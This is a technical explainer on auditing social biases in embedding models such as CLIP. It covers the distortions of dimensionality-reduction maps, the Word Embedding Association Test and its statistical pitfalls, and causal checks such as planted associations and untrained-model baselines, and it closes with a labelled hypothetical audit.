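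The two most common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, concentrate on keeping neighbours together. For each item $x_i$, t-SNE first converts the distances to all other items into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is different for each item. The software chooses it so that every item has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets with a parameter called perplexity. It then averages the probabilities for both directions of a pair and scales them so that all pairs together add up to 1. This gives one number $p_{ij}$ per pair. Next, it places a dot $y_i$ on the plane for each item and computes similar numbers from the distances between dots:

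$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

UMAP works similarly. It links each item to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and weights the links relative to the local spacing. It then places each item as a dot on the plane, pulls linked dots together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. One setting controls how tightly the dots can be packed.

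These steps explain why several features of such maps can be meaningless:

- **The size of a cluster.** Both methods adapt to the local spacing. If one group of items is spread out ten times as widely as another, $\sigma_i$ becomes ten times as large and the probabilities stay the same, so t-SNE can draw both groups at the same size.
- **The distance between clusters.** With $\sigma_i=1$, the numerator of the first formula is about 10⁻⁸ at a distance of 6 and about 10⁻³¹ at a distance of 12. Both are practically zero, so t-SNE has almost no reason to draw the second cluster farther away than the first.
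- **Gaps.** Dots that are not neighbours repel one another, so a continuous range of items can break up into separate islands, especially if the number of neighbours is set low.

Researchers describe UMAP's treatment of long distances in different ways. *Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) chose UMAP partly because it preserves global structure well, while *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both t-SNE and UMAP as preserving local structure. The year phrases provide a simple test because their true order is known. With default settings, UMAP's one-dimensional version of CLIP's timeline had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the true order, compared with 0.96 for the straight projection. When Tekaya and colleagues tuned UMAP's settings to maximise this correlation, it rose to 0.99. An auditor studying an unknown association can't tune UMAP this way, because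 they have no known order to compare against.

It's best to use a map to come up with questions and to answer them in the original embedding space. If "surgeon" appears near "man" on a map, the auditor should compare the cosines between the original embeddings. Redrawing the map with different settings and random starting positions also helps, since a pattern that disappears is probably an artefact.

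### Labelling the regions of a map

A plain map also becomes unreadable when it contains thousands of categories. Concept Splatters, the tool by Grossmann and colleagues, combines a UMAP map with a hierarchy of human concepts, such as WordNet, a large database of word meanings. For each concept at the chosen level, the tool estimates the density of that concept's items across the map and colours the regions where it exceeds a threshold. It labels the regions with a few typical items. The user can move down the hierarchy, for instance from "organism" to "dog", or circle any area to see which concepts it contains.

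If a concept splits into two regions, the network may make a distinction that the hierarchy does not. In a simple network trained on pictures of clothes, "shirt" formed two regions, one for long sleeves and the other for short sleeves or none. Overlapping regions suggest that the network confuses the concepts. The clothing network misclassified pictures mainly where "shirt" overlapped with "T-shirt" and "pullover".

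Grossmann and colleagues tried the tool with four people from different backgrounds, in sessions averaging 45 minutes. Three explored 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, and a plant scientist explored flowers. The participants found mislabelled pictures in the overlap between cats and dogs, and an unexpected similarity between whales, sea lions and megaliths. One noticed a small, separate region of photographs of people holding fish. Earlier research had shown that networks learn to recognise these fish by the hands holding them. The map alone cannot show that a network does this, because the network could group the pictures together without using the hands to name the fish.

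A study with four participants and no comparison tool is not enough to show that Concept Splatters works better than a plain map. UMAP's distortions also affect the regions. Grossmann and colleagues measured how often items lie closer to the centre of their own class than to that of another. Across ten classes of clothing, the correlation between this measure and the network's accuracy was 0.91 in the original space and 0.85 on the map. The tool can redraw the map for a selected concept, which reduces false overlaps. But when one participant did this, the trophy fish moved much closer to the other fish, although the embeddings had not changed. The user's settings add a further distortion, because a higher density threshold removes small regions first, and those may contain the rare associations an auditor is looking for.

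### Maps made of cells

CLIPedia arranges its items with a self-organising map, a grid of cells that each hold a vector from the original space. Training starts with random vectors. The software picks an item, finds the cell with the closest vector, and moves that vector and those of the neighbouring cells towards the item. Over many rounds, the neighbourhood shrinks, so the grid first takes on the overall arrangement of the items and then the details. CLIPedia's main grid has 32 by 32 cells, and its opposite edges join, so no cell is at a border. Each cell has its own smaller ring of cells, giving 32,324 in total.

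A self-organising map has two measures of error. The quantisation error is the average distance between an item and its closest cell. The topographic error is the share of items whose closest and second-closest cells are not neighbours on the grid. Such items show where the map has separated nearby parts of the original space. Nickl used both measures to choose the best of 32 rounds of training. Because each cell has a real vector, one can also calculate the distance between two neighbouring cells in the original space.

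On the screen, however, all neighbouring cells are equally far apart, whether their vectors are almost identical or widely separated. The area of a region depends on the training data. Pictures make up only 7% of CLIPedia's items, but Nickl trained the grid on equal numbers of pictures and texts, so pictures take up more of the map than their share of the collection. The finished map has a region of almost only texts surrounded by a region of almost only pictures. This split is the modality gap again, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a boundary between topics.

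### Local axes

LatentGandr, a tool by Li and colleagues, helps people explore the latent space of an image generator without flattening the whole space at once. It divides the space into small neighbourhoods and finds the main directions of variation within each one. An earlier tool, GANSlider, has one slider for each of the main directions in which the whole space varies. These directions are straight, so moving a slider can take the user off the manifold, where the generator's pictures become less reliable.

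This works because a small piece of a curved surface is almost flat. Moving 0.1 along a tangent to a circle of radius 1 takes you 0.005 away from the circle, but moving 0.5 takes you 0.12 away. The deviation grows roughly with the square of the distance, and LatentGandr uses this to choose the size of its neighbourhoods. It measures how the spread of items in each direction grows as a neighbourhood gets larger. Spread along the manifold grows in proportion to the radius, spread due to curvature grows with its square, and noise stays about the same. For a generator of wild animal pictures, the method estimated five real dimensions. Six local axes represented the data more accurately than eight global ones.

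The better fit did not make people more accurate. When fifteen university students tried to recreate six animal pictures with each tool, their results were about equally close to the targets, but LatentGandr took more time and more interactions. Participants found it easier to choose a good starting point in LatentGandr and easier to make fine adjustments with GANSlider's sliders.

Local axes are also hard to compare. The first axis in one neighbourhood might change the shape of the ears and the first axis in the next might change the colour of the fur, so an auditor cannot follow the effect of a single direction across the whole space. Users still rely on a flat overview to choose a neighbourhood. LatentGandr places overlapping neighbourhoods near one another there but hides the links between them to reduce clutter, so users cannot tell which ones overlap. It generates each neighbourhood's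 thumbnail from the average of its members. If a neighbourhood is too large for its curvature, that average lies off the manifold.

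## Testing whether an association is real

A difference between two groups of items may be an accident of which items the auditor picked, even after correcting for the zero point, the modality gap and hubs. It may also be a stable feature of the embeddings that doesn't affect any product built with the model. A statistical test can show how likely an accident is, but finding out whether an association matters requires examining what the model does.

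### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is modeled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the psychological test, people sort words as fast as they can. Most are faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT, which replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

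The test needs four lists. The two target sets, $X$ and $Y$, contain examples of the concepts under study, such as flowers and insects. The two attribute sets, $A$ and $B$, define a contrast, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target $w$ gets the score

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

For vectors of length 1, the average cosine with a list equals the dot product with the list's average vector. The score is therefore a position on a bipolar axis whose poles are averaged queries. The effect size compares the two target groups on this axis:

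$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

An offset that shifts all scores equally cancels in the numerator, so the axis scores do not need to be centred. For the same reason, $d$ does not show whether one group leans towards $A$ and the other towards $B$, or both lean the same way to different degrees.

A permutation test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance. The software pools the targets, divides them into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way, and computes the difference in scores for each division. The one-sided p-value is the share of divisions whose difference is at least as large as the real one. If the labels "flower" and "insect" were unrelated to the scores, many of the other divisions would usually produce a difference at least that large.

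In an illustrative case, two photographs of surgeons score 0.06 and 0.04 on an axis from "woman" to "man", and two photographs of nurses score 0.00 and 0.02. The group averages are 0.05 and 0.01, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0224, so

$$d=\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.0224}\approx1.8$$

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large. But there are only six ways to divide four photographs into a first and a second pair. The real division has the largest difference of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest possible p-value with two items per group. The minimum is 1/20 with three items per group, 1/252 with five and 1/12,870 with eight.

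Two details of the calculation can change the reported numbers. The standard deviation above divides by the number of scores, and dividing by one less than that number gives an effect size of 1.55. The p-value formula that Caliskan and colleagues print counts only divisions with a strictly larger difference, although their description includes equal differences. For the four photographs, the printed formula gives a p-value of zero, which so little data cannot justify.

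The effect size also ignores the scale of the scores. If the four scores were 0.006, 0.004, 0.000 and 0.002, both $d$ and the p-value would stay the same. For groups of equal size, one can rewrite the effect size as

$$d=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{V+\Delta^2/4}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $V$ is the average variance within the groups. As $V$ shrinks towards zero, $d$ approaches its maximum of 2, however small $\Delta$ is. Two groups that differ by a thousandth of a cosine can come close to the maximum if they differ consistently. A report should therefore give the raw difference next to the effect size.

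### Results for words and pictures

Caliskan and colleagues used word lists from earlier psychological studies to apply the test to GloVe, a set of word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The table shows five of their results. In each row, the first target is associated with the first attribute.

| Targets | Attributes | Words per target set | Effect size | p-value (rounded up) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
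| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

They replicated all eight of the human findings they tried. They also tested the names from an experiment in which researchers sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names received 50% more interview invitations than those with African American names. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 for one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 for another.

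The p-values in the table are easy to misread because they concern variation between words, whereas those in a human study concern variation between people. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan explain this difference in an earlier version of the work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). The test is roughly like measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the training text without measuring how much the writers differ. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ is therefore no evidence that a model trained on other text would show the same association. Caliskan and colleagues checked that separately by repeating the tests with another corpus and another kind of word vector, and got similar results.

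A comparison with official statistics is more persuasive than any of the p-values. Across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. Such a close match to figures that were not used in the test is unlikely to be due to chance. It also complicates the use of the word "bias", because some of the information in the vectors about who does which job is accurate.

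Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the test to pictures. They replaced the words in all four lists with photographs, using a sunset for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant". They tested iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2, which learned to match altered versions of the same picture. Both models were trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, without labels.

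Of 15 associations known from human studies, eight appeared in at least one of the models. Both models placed men closer to careers and women closer to family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74. Both also placed Black people closer to weapons and white people closer to tools. But a preference for lighter skin was strong in iGPT (1.26) and absent in SimCLRv2 (−0.19), so the training pictures alone do not determine which associations a model learns.

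Steed and Caliskan used a lenient threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.1. With two models per test, an association that does not exist would pass in at least one model about 19% of the time, or nearly three times in 15 tests. The eight findings are stronger than this suggests, because each has a p-value below 0.05 in at least one model. However, two of them are from versions of the same weapons test, one with older objects and one with newer objects.

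They also checked how often the test finds an association that isn't there by shuffling the pictures of flowers, insects and pleasant and unpleasant things into random groups 1,000 times. The p-value fell below 0.1 in 10.3% of the shuffles and below 0.01 in 1.2%, close to the 10% and 1% expected by chance. The test cannot rule out that the pictures differ in something other than the intended concept, such as the colour of the background. Steed and Caliskan tried to prevent this by choosing pictures that showed a person or object alone against a plain background.

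Seven of the human associations did not appear in either model. Most of the tests for them had fewer than ten pictures per target group, so Steed and Caliskan attribute the missing results to small samples and warn against treating them as proof that a model is unbiased.

### Can the choice of words decide the result?

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Its first argument is that word frequency affects the cosine similarities WEAT uses. In GloVe and in word2vec's skip-gram vectors, the square of a vector's length grows with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A word that is neutral in the training text has the same dot product with "male" and "female", but the cosine divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose "male" has length 3, "female" has length 4,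 and "door" has length 5 and a dot product of 6 with each. The cosines are then 0.4 with "male" and 0.3 with "female", so "door" appears more associated with "male".

Their second argument is that with one word in each target set, the effect size is 2 or −2 whatever the words are. The sign depends on the attribute words, as their comparison of "door" with "curtain" shows.

| Attribute words | Effect size | p-value | Their reading |
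| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "masculine", "feminine" | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male |
| "girlish", "boyish" | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| "woman", "man" | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female |

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the first and third results as highly significant, but that depends on the strict inequality in the printed formula. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so a correctly computed p-value, which counts ties, can never be lower than 0.5, and none of the results about doors would be significant. The original tests had between 6 and 32 words in each target set, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

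The reversal between "masculine" and "woman" is a more serious problem, because longer lists reduce it without eliminating it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues guarded against the suspicion of picking convenient words by using only psychologists' existing lists. Auditors with free-form queries have no such lists and must write their own phrases, so they are more open to that suspicion.

The frequency argument can also be partly answered. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that gender words usually come in pairs of similar frequency, such as "boy" and "girl". Lists such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant" may not be matched in this way. Their proof covers word vectors that factorise a table of word counts, and CLIP learns differently. But common things seem to have higher cosines in CLIP as well, so matching word frequencies is still sensible.

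As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It takes the differences between paired words, such as "woman" − "man", finds their main direction $b$, and scores a word's vector $w$ by its dot product $w\cdot b$, without dividing by the vector's length. For word2vec, one can also calculate the score that vectors would give if they reproduced the word counts exactly, which separates the model's contribution from the text's. For 200 common words drawn at random from outside the lists of stereotyped and gender-specific words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. The vectors amplified the association for stereotyped words, from an average of 0.253 to 0.450, and for "nurse", from 0.190 to 1.047.

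RIPA scores also depend on wording. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that RIPA needs attribute words in pairs, and that how they are paired can change the scores considerably. The paper therefore computes RIPA for all pairs of feminine and masculine words and reports the lowest, middle and highest scores. An auditor could score paraphrases of a query and report the same three values.

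Translating a test's word lists literally can also distort its results through grammatical gender. The Spanish version of WEAT translated the science and art lists word by word, and nearly all the nouns on both lists were feminine, including "ciencia" and "escultura". Words of the same grammatical gender lie closer together in Spanish word vectors, which made the results misleading. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues rewrote the lists with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2020).

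Current language models embed whole sentences, so the tester must also choose a sentence to put each word in. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of bias measures for such models, found that results depend on the sentence template and on which part of the model supplies the embedding.

Free-form querying also makes false positives more likely, because an auditor can try many queries. An auditor who tries 100 combined queries at a significance threshold of 0.05 should expect about five significant results even if the model has learned none of the associations. A safe correction is to divide the threshold by the number of queries, which gives 0.0005 here. Alternatively, the auditor can explore one half of the collection freely and test only the most interesting finding on the other half.

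### From embeddings to behaviour

Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it uses only the embeddings, and extrinsic if it uses the performance of an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of measure correlate. They trained word vectors with word2vec and fastText and varied how biased the vectors were. For some versions, they removed up to 5% of the training text to leave a higher proportion of stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences. For others, they moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They computed WEAT for every version and trained an application on its vectors.

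The first application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system makes more errors when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. The second was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where a biased system works better for posts about some groups than others. If WEAT were a good predictor, every combination of application, vectors and measure should have shown a clear positive correlation.

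Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent correlation between WEAT scores and bias in any of the applications. For coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. When they considered only how much of the hate speech the system found, the correlation was positive if they had altered the finished vectors and negative if they had altered the training text. Spanish showed no positive correlation overall, for either women or migrants. They conclude that WEAT can be used to describe human texts but should not be used to measure progress in removing bias from applications.

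Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different biases. WEAT used words for careers, science, family and art, which resemble the coreference sentences far more than abusive tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with target and attribute words from each application's test data. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even when the vectors had a WEAT score of zero, the coreference application was still biased, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

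In language models too, an intrinsic measure correlates better with behaviour when both are computed on the same data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several measures of behaviour in an earlier study, which had used the same dataset for both. When the intrinsic measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation. An association measured with general-purpose phrases may therefore predict little about a specific use, and measuring it on the application's own data is already partly a test of the application.

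Some of the evidence is positive. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* compared five language models on a task that assigns occupations to biographies, and one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the bias in the results. However, five models are too few to rely on, and other measures did worse. A more recent paper, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), reached the negative conclusion in its title. Its review of the field adds that intrinsic measures can disagree with one another, and that changing a model's score on one may not change the model's behaviour.

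### What 131 image-text models have in common

For models like CLIP, the largest comparison is by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They ran 26 association tests on each of 131 models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters. All the tests used pleasant and unpleasant attributes. The targets were flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, or groups of people by race, gender and age. Some tests used only pictures, some used only text, and the rest compared pictures with text.

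In 78.86% of the 3,406 results, the association had the same direction as in people. Ghate and colleagues count an effect size of 0.2 or more as significant, and 70.23% of the results reached that threshold. The threshold is low because, with 25 items in each group, random labels would reach it about a quarter of the time.

They also replaced the attribute words and pictures of earlier tests with ones that people had rated for pleasantness. In the text-only tests, this reduced the variance of the effect sizes by about a third, so a good part of the apparent variation between text results had come from the choice of attributes.

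The training data predicted a model's associations better than its size or architecture did. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality performed better but tended to have stronger biases. SigLIP 2 had lower gender bias, but its makers had filtered its data specifically to weaken such associations.

Ghate and colleagues then correlated the effect sizes with accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. The correlation was 0.56 for flowers and insects and 0.78 for instruments and weapons. For gender, it was −0.51 and −0.27 in two of the settings. Women usually have the more pleasant associations in such tests, so a negative correlation means that more accurate models tended to associate men more strongly with pleasantness, or women less strongly.

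These figures measure how well models do their tasks, but not whether a model with a strong gender association treats men and women differently in those tasks. The correlations are probably high because a better model has learned more about everything, including that people like flowers. The 131 models also share many datasets and designs, so they provide less evidence than 131 independent models would. In an audit, a weak model may show no social bias simply because it has learned little. Running the flower and insect test first can reveal this. If that test doesn't show the expected association, the lack of a gender association is very weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

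### Auditing the output directly

If the model produces images, an auditor can examine those instead of the embeddings. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents Concept2Concept, a framework and interactive tool for auditing text-to-image models. It describes the images a model generates for a set of prompts in terms of concepts people can understand, and defines its measures on those concepts. The prompts can be the auditor's own or come from a dataset of real ones. The tool is meant for people with or without technical training.

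The basic quantity is a conditional probability, such as the share of images generated for "a surgeon" that show a man. In a hypothetical audit, 160 of 200 such images show a man, or 80%, compared with 65% for the prompt "a person at work". The 65% reflects the model's general tendency to show men, and the additional 15 percentage points are specific to surgeons.

This measures behaviour, so the auditor doesn't have to infer it from distances. But it doesn't show where in the model the association arises, and the results apply only to the prompts the auditor tried. If software rather than a person identifies the concepts in the images, the software's own associations can affect the counts, as happens when a second model supplies the labels.

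### Planting an association, changing a feature, removing the training

Correlations between measures leave the cause open, so the stronger tests change something and observe the result.

An auditor can plant a known association in the training data and check whether the audit recovers it. For instance, they could train copies of a small image-text model on data where bakers wear green hats in 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the pictures. If the queries detect the link at 5% and 20% but not at 1%, the method's detection limit is between 1% and 5%, and a later audit that finds nothing rules out only associations above that limit. If the queries detect the link at 0%, the method produces false positives.

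*Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) reports an experiment close to this one. It used Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the digit to an adjustable degree. The encoder was more biased when the correlation was stronger. The bias tended to appear early in training, because colour is easier to learn than shape. The paper measured bias with a theoretical model rather than with queries, so it does not show that a search would have found the colour. Social associations are also subtler, so a method that finds the colour could still miss them.

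Another approach is to change one feature inside the model and watch the output. With embeddings of length 1, the simplest change is to use orthogonal negation to remove a direction $g$, such as the normalised difference between "man" and "woman", from every stored item. Every item then scores zero on the gender axis by construction, which proves nothing, so the auditor has to check a different result, such as the ranking for "surgeon". If $q$ is the embedding of "surgeon" and $x$ that of an item, their dot product changes by $-(x\cdot g)(g\cdot q)$. Suppose $g\cdot q$ is 0.1, and a man and a woman have positions of 0.05 and −0.05 along $g$. The man's score falls by 0.005 and the woman's rises by the same amount, which reverses their order if he was less than 0.01 ahead.

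Inside a deep network, no such formula gives the effect, so one has to run the model to measure it. Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments from 2026 are a recent example that includes a good comparison. Moving an activation towards the next day barely affected the predicted hour, but moving it equally far in another direction did affect it. Without the second result, the first might have meant only that small changes don't affect the model's output.

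Removing a feature can also leave the association in the model. When Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 neurons from the melanoma classifier, it stayed almost as sensitive to red skin as before. For word vectors, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg's finding that words still cluster by gender after a gender direction is removed. If removing a feature does not change the output, the rest of the representation may still contain the association.

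The third test repeats the audit on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. Any association the audit finds there cannot come from learning. This control is especially important for effect sizes because they do not depend on scale. An untrained network maps all pictures into a narrow cone, so the differences between them are tiny. These differences can still give a large $d$ if they are consistent, for example because most portraits in one group are brighter.

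Random weights can favour either group, so an auditor could draw 99 sets of them, rather than rely on one untrained model, and compute the effect size for each. If the trained model's effect is larger than all 99, its one-sided p-value is 1/100. This p-value accounts for variation between models, which permuting words or pictures leaves out. The comparison can't show which part of the training produced the effect, so it works best together with a planted association.

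### One question from start to finish

Suppose a hospital group's staff directory searches portraits with an open image-text model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model links surgery to men and nursing to women. All figures below are made up.

Before looking at any results, the auditor writes ten phrases for each profession and collects portraits of 30 men and 30 women. Everyone wears the same green scrubs in front of the same wall, so neither clothing nor setting can indicate the profession. On the axis from "nurse" to "surgeon", the men's portraits score 0.012 higher on average than the women's, with an effect size of 0.9. Only two of 10,000 random divisions of the portraits give a difference that large, so chance in the selection of portraits is not a plausible explanation.

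The men might still differ from the women in some irrelevant way, such as standing closer to the camera. So the auditor scores the same portraits on 500 axes between phrases that have nothing to do with work or gender, such as "a photo taken in March" and "a photo taken in June". Only four of these axes separate men from women as well as the profession axis does, so a general difference between the two sets of portraits is an unlikely cause. If 200 did, the finding would have little to do with professions.

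The auditor next checks whether the result depends on the wording. Ten phrases for each profession give 100 possible axes, and the men score higher on 94 of them. A result near 50 would have meant that the finding depended on a few phrases. The auditor then repeats the test with portraits from another country. The difference is 0.010, so the finding is unlikely to be a peculiarity of the first collection. The modality gap needs no correction here, because the test only compares pictures with one another on the same phrases.

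The auditor now runs the test on 99 untrained copies of the model. Their effect sizes range from −0.7 to 0.6, all below the trained model's 0.9. The trained model must therefore have learned something that produces the result, because the architecture and the pixels alone do not explain it.

None of this shows that the directory treats anyone differently. To test that, the auditor fills it with portraits of 200 male and 200 female surgeons and searches for "surgeon". Sixteen of the first 20 results are men, which would happen less than 1% of the time if gender made no difference. The search uses exact nearest neighbours, so it missed no closer portraits, and the results change little with a hub correction, so the imbalance isn't due to a few portraits that turn up in most searches.

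Finally, the auditor removes the gender direction from the embeddings and searches again, and the number of men falls to 11. When the auditor instead removes random directions that change the embeddings by the same amount, the number stays between 15 and 17. The ranking therefore depends on gender rather than on some other difference between the portraits.

If the first search had returned ten men and ten women, the auditor could not yet have concluded that the model does not associate surgeons with men, because a test too weak to detect the association can also return a balanced list. To check that the test can detect it, the auditor would have to train a copy of the model further on captions that call only men surgeons, then confirm that the same search on that copy returns mostly men.
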